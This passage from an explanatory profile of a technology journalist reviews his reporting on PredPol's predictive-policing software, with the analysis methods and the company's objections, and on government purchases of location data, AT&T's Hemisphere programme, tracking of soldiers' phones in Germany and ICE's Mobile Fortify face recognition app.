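The reporters then matched each prediction to a census block group, an area that usually has 600 to 3,000 people. Block groups are much bigger than PredPol's boxes, but they were the smallest areas with recent figures on race and income. The reporters ranked the block groups in each jurisdiction by number of predictions and compared the top 5% and the bottom 5% with the jurisdiction as a whole.

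In Salisbury, Maryland, for example, the block groups where the software most often suggested patrols were on average at least 51% Black, about twice the share in the middle of the ranking (at least 26%). Both figures are minimums because census estimates for small areas have wide margins of error, and the reporters used the lowest value.

Across all 38 jurisdictions, the reporters counted the places where each group's share was higher than in the jurisdiction overall:

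| Residents | Higher share in most-targeted areas | Higher share in least-targeted areas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black | 25 of 38 | 6 of 38 |
| Latino | 21 of 38 | 7 of 38 |
| White | 8 of 38 | 28 of 38 |

Income followed a similar pattern. Households earning under $45,000 were over-represented in the most-targeted areas in 27 jurisdictions, while households earning over $200,000 were over-represented in only eight.

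If PredPol had chosen areas at random, each group would be over-represented in very roughly half of the places, so 21 out of 38 for Latino residents is weak evidence on its own. The figures for White residents are much harder to explain by chance. The method also gives correlations between the number of predictions and the make-up of each block group, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. The median was 0.16 for Black residents, 0.14 for Latino residents, −0.26 for White residents and 0.27 for low-income households. These correlations are low, and they suggest that poverty mattered at least as much as race. Ten jurisdictions did not follow the pattern at all, in some cases because the boxes covered shopping-centre car parks in wealthier areas.

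Large block groups could also hide some of the disparity. To test this, the reporters looked at individual blocks in 135 block groups whose population had changed little since the 2010 census. In 89 of them, the most-targeted block had a higher share of Black or Latino residents than the typical block around it. In the Northridge area of Los Angeles, every prediction in one mostly White block group fell on a block where almost everyone was Latino. The check is useful but not conclusive, because the 135 are only 2% of all the block groups.

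### The company's objections

PredPol, which had renamed itself Geolitica in March 2021, acknowledged that the reports "appeared to be" its own. But its chief executive, Brian MacDonald, called the data "incomplete", without explaining why, and "erroneous", for which he gave two reasons.

MacDonald said that the files for at least 20 departments included reports the company had generated for testing after those departments stopped being customers. The reporters had already found date problems in the data for exactly 20 departments and removed those predictions. They offered to show him the dates they had used. MacDonald offered them free use of the software on public crime data if they dropped the data they were using for the story, and he stopped replying when they declined.

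MacDonald's other complaint was about Jacksonville, Texas, where one block group of 1,810 people received 12,187 predictions in 613 days, or nearly 20 a day. He said the police there had set up too many shifts by mistake, which produced extra predictions. The reporters kept the figures because the police had received the predictions. That is reasonable, but the daily number is a poor guide to the software's normal output. The comparison between neighbourhoods is more reliable, since the extra shifts would presumably have inflated the count all over town.

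MacDonald's main defence was that the software had no information about race, and that if some areas got more boxes, it was because people there reported more crime. Sankin and colleagues answered with federal survey data, which show that victims reported only 40% of violent crimes and less than a third of property crimes in 2020. White victims were less likely to report violent crime than Black or Hispanic victims, and people earning $50,000 or more reported crimes 12% less often than those earning $25,000 or less.

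This answer is correct but incomplete, because a 12% gap in how often victims call the police is far too small to explain the biggest disparities. In Elgin, Illinois, the software made 2,900 predictions in 29 months for the area around one low-income housing complex, about 19 times the 154 it made for a mostly White area four miles away. Real differences in crime could account for much of that disparity, and so could heavier policing, because the data feed also included incidents that officers reported themselves. PredPol's founders acknowledged in a 2018 paper that such software can create a feedback loop, in which police attention leads to more arrests and then to more predictions. They also described a version that would spread predictions more evenly but be somewhat less accurate. The company did not adopt it, and MacDonald said it would have reduced protection for the neighbourhoods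 with the most victims.

According to the headline, the software "perpetuates" biases. Singal questioned that word in *Liberal Condescension And Statistical Dishonesty Won't Help Crime Victims*. He had a point, because more predictions in poorer neighbourhoods do not in themselves prove bias. Mattu also acknowledged to Numlock News that "crime isn't spread equally across a place". The published method is worded more carefully than the headline. Its conclusion is that the algorithm "at best" reproduced existing policing, and would reinforce it if officers followed the suggestions.

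### Where the police actually went

The exposed files are strong evidence of where PredPol suggested patrols, but they don't show whether officers went. To find out, the reporters made more than 100 public records requests, and almost every agency refused to release its patrol data. Portage, Michigan, supplied two days' worth. Plainfield, New Jersey, supplied more, and its records, which may have been incomplete, showed officers responding to less than 2% of predictions.

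Eleven agencies released records of more than 270,000 arrests, and the most-targeted areas in their jurisdictions had high arrest rates. But the rate in a predicted area was about the same whether or not PredPol had made a prediction that day. This fits the idea that the software pointed police to places they already went, and gives little support to the idea that it caused extra arrests. In Elgin, the deputy police chief called the software "policing bias-by-proxy", but also said officers were at the housing complex because of other police programmes.

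The files also could not show whether the predictions were correct. PredPol promised that patrols would deter criminals, so a quiet shift might mean a wrong prediction or a successful patrol. The Markup later tested the software's accuracy in *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023). Less than 1% of the predictions matched a crime reported later, according to The Markup's *Senators Demand Justice Department Halt Funding to Predictive Policing Programs* (2024). Deterrence could explain such a low figure only if officers had visited most of the boxes, and Plainfield's records suggest that they seldom did.

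### What became of PredPol

Geolitica was already losing customers when the investigation appeared. Los Angeles, its original partner, had dropped the software in 2020. Only 15 of the 38 agencies were still paying for it, and two of those 15 had stopped using it. Geolitica closed in 2023. According to EFF, it was reportedly being bought by SoundThinking, which makes the gunshot detector ShotSpotter and had bought a rival prediction program in 2018. The investigation may have hastened the closure, but several departments had left earlier because they found the software useless or could not tell whether it worked.

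Cameron's own contribution is clearer in the follow-up about federal money. Gizmodo's *Justice Department Admits* disclosed a letter from the department telling members of Congress it had no "specific records" of how many police agencies had spent its main justice grants on predictive policing. It could name five cities, with grants from $12,805 to $774,808. EPIC, a privacy group, cites the story under Cameron's name alone and dates it 17 March 2022. In January 2024, Cameron, by then at WIRED, was first to report that seven Democratic members of Congress wanted the department to stop such grants unless it could ensure police would not use the software in discriminatory ways.

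## Government records and purchased data: surveillance reporting at WIRED

Cameron's main stories at WIRED are about data on where people carried their phones, whom they called and what they posted online, whereas the PredPol files were about places. US agencies can often buy such data from companies, even when demanding it might require a warrant. WIRED also covered face recognition, which immigration officers were using on people in the street by 2025, but it is less clear how much of that reporting was Cameron's.

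### How agencies buy location data

Location data usually comes from ordinary apps. Weather, navigation, coupon and "family safety" apps ask for a phone's location and can share it with almost anyone, as EFF explains. Data brokers pay the developers for this data, often per user, and resell it. Their customers include the military, the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). The data identifies each phone by its advertising ID, a code that lets advertisers recognise the device. Although the code doesn't contain a name, where the phone is every night often reveals who owns it.

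In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that the government needs a warrant to make a phone company hand over seven days of location history. It extended this reasoning to shorter periods in *Chatrie v. United States* in June 2026. According to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* (2026), agencies say the *Carpenter* rule covers only data they compel a company to disclose, and that they can therefore still buy similar data without a warrant. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to ban many of these purchases, but the Senate did not take it up.

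### The FBI's admission

FBI director Christopher Wray admitted at a Senate Intelligence Committee hearing on 8 March 2023 that the bureau had bought commercial data in the past. At the same hearing, Democratic senator Ron Wyden revealed that an outside panel had written a "lengthy report" for the intelligence agencies on government data purchases. EPIC (2023) then requested the report under the Freedom of Information Act.

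Cameron's report on the hearing was headlined "The FBI Just Admitted It Bought US Location Data". Boing Boing's *FBI admits to circumventing warrant laws by using capitalism instead* (2023) credits Cameron alone and describes this as the bureau's first open admission of the purchase. The evidence is strong because it is the director's own public testimony. The story required no leak and was useful mainly because it drew attention to an answer that anyone could have heard.

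Wray had spoken of past purchases, but in March 2026 his successor, Kash Patel, told the same committee that the bureau buys commercially available data and that this had produced "valuable intelligence". The Washington Times (2026) called the statement a reversal of Wray's. *FBI Says Why Get a Warrant When You Have Kash* (Uren, 2026) reports that a senator had asked Patel specifically about location data, and that he replied in general terms about the information the bureau purchases. Patel could have said that this information did not include location data, so it is reasonable to take his answer as a yes. Wyden called the practice a violation of the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, while the Republican senator Tom Cotton defended it.

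The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) also seems to have stopped buying location data and then resumed. In 2023 its inspector general found that ICE, Customs and Border Protection (CBP) and the Secret Service, all then part of DHS, had bought or used such data without first completing the privacy assessments that federal law requires, according to Biometric Update's *DHS quietly built pathway to track Americans through advertising data economy*. ICE ended its programme that year. In March 2026, Wyden (2026) and other lawmakers asked for a second investigation because public contracting documents indicated that ICE had recently resumed buying the data.

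### Hemisphere and AT&T's phone records

In November 2023, Cameron and Dhruv Mehrotra, who had found the PredPol files while at Gizmodo, reported in WIRED that a programme giving police access to AT&T's phone records was still running, now called Data Analytical Services. The New York Times had exposed it ten years earlier under the name Hemisphere. Techdirt's *Ron Wyden Wants To Know Why The DEA Still Has On-Demand Access* quotes the WIRED story at length.

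Wyden (2023) described how the program works in a letter to the attorney general. All requests go to a single AT&T analyst in Atlanta, who searches call records dating back to 1987. According to an old government slide deck, the company was adding 4 billion records a day, or about 1.5 trillion a year, which fits WIRED's figure of more than a trillion. A search can return the target's calls and location, and the calls of everyone the target was in contact with. The records also cover calls that AT&T carries for other phone companies, so they can include people who are not AT&T customers.

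Hemisphere is not a simple purchase, because police also have to send AT&T a legal demand. This is usually a subpoena, however, and many agencies can issue one without asking a judge. (California and Texas require a court order.)

Wyden attached an undated white paper from the White House drug policy office, which had paid for much of the service. The office gave no new money from 2013 to 2016, but some regional drug task forces hired AT&T directly in those years. It resumed funding in 2017 and paused again in 2021, when money left over from 2020 kept the service going. The yearly grants from 2009 to 2022 add up to only $6.19 million, about 70% of it awarded before 2013.

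The white paper also describes the service as "strictly limited to counternarcotics investigations" and subject to routine audits. But officials at the Houston task force that manages the contract told Wyden's staff that searches did not have to support a drug case. WIRED reported that agencies had used the service in other kinds of investigation, as noted in EPIC's *Sen. Wyden Reveals New Details About the Massive Hemisphere Surveillance Program* (2023).

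The money reaches AT&T through a grant to the Houston task force, so the Justice Department does not have to carry out and publish a privacy assessment of the programme. Wyden asked the department to release dozens of unclassified pages about Hemisphere that it had marked "Law Enforcement Sensitive". Until they are released, the public cannot judge how well they support his doubts about the programme's legality.

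AT&T would not discuss the programme with WIRED beyond saying that it has to comply with lawful subpoenas. That is true, but no law requires it to keep decades of call records for the police. WIRED also found documents showing that AT&T staff attended law enforcement conferences in Texas as recently as 2018 to teach officers how to use the service.

Wyden's staff did much of the work behind the story, including questioning officials for a year. Cameron and Mehrotra added the evidence of how police learned about the service and used it.

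### Soldiers' phones in Germany

A year later, Cameron and Mehrotra (2024) examined the data trade from the buyer's side in *Anyone Can Buy Data Tracking U.S. Soldiers and Spies to Nuclear Vaults*, working with the German public broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk and the news site Netzpolitik.org. They analysed 3.6 billion location points collected over about a month from up to 11 million advertising IDs in Germany. Some points were milliseconds apart and accurate to within metres, according to Techdirt's *Lithuanian Adtech Firm And Florida Data Broker Trafficked In Sensitive U.S. Military* (2025).

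The reporters drew boundaries around military sites and followed the phones that appeared inside them. They tracked 189 devices within one high-security German installation. Others went from US barracks to offices, restaurants and bars, and four went from Ramstein Air Base to brothels, as Lawfare recounts. They also traced devices to service members' homes, their children's schools, and aircraft shelters at a base where the United States is thought to keep nuclear weapons. A foreign intelligence service could use such records to learn guard routines or find someone to blackmail.

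The investigation showed that this kind of tracking is possible and cheap, but it did not find that a foreign government had done it. Phones inside a base may belong to contractors or visitors, so the number of devices is not a count of soldiers.

The broker supplied the data to WIRED free of charge, according to heise online's *Media research*, although Techdirt wrote that WIRED had bought it. Free access makes the finding more worrying, since a buyer might have left a payment record.

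The broker was Datastream Group, a company in Florida. 404 Media's *The Murky Ad-Tech World Powering Surveillance of US Military Personnel*, a follow-up produced with WIRED's support, reports that Datastream told Wyden's office the data came from Eskimi, a Lithuanian advertising technology firm, and that Eskimi denied any involvement. The dispute suggests how hard it would be for the people in the data to find out which app their data came from.

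### ICE and social media

In October 2025 Cameron was the sole author of "ICE Wants to Build Out a 24/7 Social Media Surveillance Team". The story returned to social media surveillance, the subject of Cameron's reporting on Denver's Geofeedia purchase, but at the federal level.

EPIC and three women who had watched or filmed immigration officers sued DHS in July 2026, accusing it of illegally keeping records on protesters. EPIC's *Complaint* (2026) cites Cameron's story to support a statement that DHS has signed and increased funding for contracts to collect social media posts. The story's headline describes something ICE wanted to do, which is weaker evidence than a signed contract.

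### Mobile Fortify

The technology news site 404 Media first revealed ICE's face recognition app, Mobile Fortify, on 26 June 2025. The app lets an officer identify someone by pointing a phone at them. The article, *ICE Is Using a New Facial Recognition App to Identify People*, relied on leaked emails, including one sent to all staff in the ICE division responsible for deportations.

The photograph the officer takes goes to a CBP system that normally checks travellers at the border. If the system finds no match, the officer can photograph the person's fingerprints, and the app compares them with the government's largest biometric database. These details come from an internal privacy form, which 404 Media obtained through a public records request and the Immigration Policy Tracking Project has summarised. Officers may scan citizens as well as immigrants, and people cannot refuse the scan. The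 government keeps the images for 15 years, even if they match nobody.

WIRED's main story on the app, published on 5 February 2026, argued that the app cannot reliably verify who someone is. Face recognition offers only likely matches. WIRED also reviewed records showing that DHS approved the app after dismantling its central privacy reviews and removing department-wide limits on face recognition. The tracking project names no writer for this story, so present evidence does not support crediting it to Cameron.

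404 Media had already reported, in *ICE's Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*, that the app gave two different names for the same woman during an immigration raid in Oregon, both of them wrong. The account came from a CBP official's testimony. ICE has told lawmakers that the app gives a "definitive" determination of immigration status and that officers should trust it over a birth certificate. The Oregon case is enough to disprove the claim that the app is definitive, though it can't show how often the app is wrong.

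WIRED reported that officers had used the app 100,000 times. A lawsuit that Illinois and Chicago filed in January 2026 alleges more than 100,000 uses in the field. The two figures may share a source, so they do not necessarily confirm each other independently.

EPIC's lawsuit gives more detail about the missing limits. A DHS directive of September 2023 prohibited face recognition for "systemic, indiscriminate, or wide-scale monitoring" and for targeting people solely because they exercised their constitutional rights. EPIC argues that DHS rescinded the directive, which disappeared from the department's website between 14 and 19 February 2025. The missing page would be weak evidence on its own, but WIRED's records also suggest that DHS rescinded the directive.

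The app also received no new privacy assessment. According to the internal form, one was required, but privacy officers at ICE and CBP decided that "existing privacy documentation is sufficient", as EPIC (2025) and other groups complained in a letter.

One of the women in the lawsuit, Nicole Cleland, was following cars that she believed belonged to immigration officers in Minnesota on 10 January 2026. A Border Patrol agent walked up to her car, addressed her by name and told her he had "facial recognition". Three days later DHS cancelled her membership of Global Entry, a fast-track border programme, without giving a reason. The timing is suspicious but does not prove that the encounter caused the cancellation. The complaint does not establish which software the agent used.

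DHS mostly avoided questions about the app. It told 404 Media that it would not "confirm or deny law enforcement capabilities or methods", although CBP confirmed that its agents used the app. ICE missed a 2 October 2025 deadline to answer senators, according to Biometric Update's *Senators demand ICE halt use of Mobile Fortify app*. 404 Media's *Congress Pushes DHS for Details on ICE's New Facial Recognition App* reported that House Democrats objected to officers using the app while it was still in beta testing.

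In April 2026, ICE's acting director, Todd Lyons, gave a fuller answer about the agency's wider practices in a letter to Representative Maxwell Frost. He wrote that officers collect biographic and biometric information to identify people they engage with, even those they do not arrest. The agency treats whatever an officer records as an official record. Lyons said officers collect this information at protests to identify people who might obstruct ICE's work. That is a legitimate aim in some cases, but it does not explain why the government would need to spend 15 years storing an image of a face that matched nobody.

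Face recognition may spread further. WIRED reported on 20 February 2026 that DHS wanted a single system for searching faces, fingerprints and iris scans across its agencies, though old records in incompatible formats could make this difficult. In June, Biometric Update reported that more than 1,000 state and local agencies might be able to use an ICE app for local police, probably a version of Mobile Fortify.

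### What AI adds to purchased data

Older analysis software mostly linked records that shared an identifier, such as a name or phone number. Large language models can also work with ordinary text, and researchers have used them to match anonymous accounts to people's LinkedIn profiles. According to Just Security, an analyst could also start with a trait, such as being likely to attend a protest, and search a collection for people who fit it. The models can give wrong answers in confident language, so a bad guess could put someone on a watchlist.

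Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, arguing that AI can assemble "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a picture of anyone's life. Amodei was in a contract dispute with the Pentagon at the time, but his argument does not depend on his being right in that dispute. The Pentagon does not count its purchases of commercial data as mass domestic surveillance. A contract that allows AI for any lawful purpose, like the one Google signed in 2026, could therefore permit the use of AI to analyse purchased records.

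Cameron has no widely cited statement on how governments should regulate AI, on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) or on the risk of human extinction from AI, though he may have discussed these subjects in an interview or a post. Readers can't infer his opinion from his choice of stories, because a reporter can investigate police software while holding almost any view about the long-term dangers of AI.
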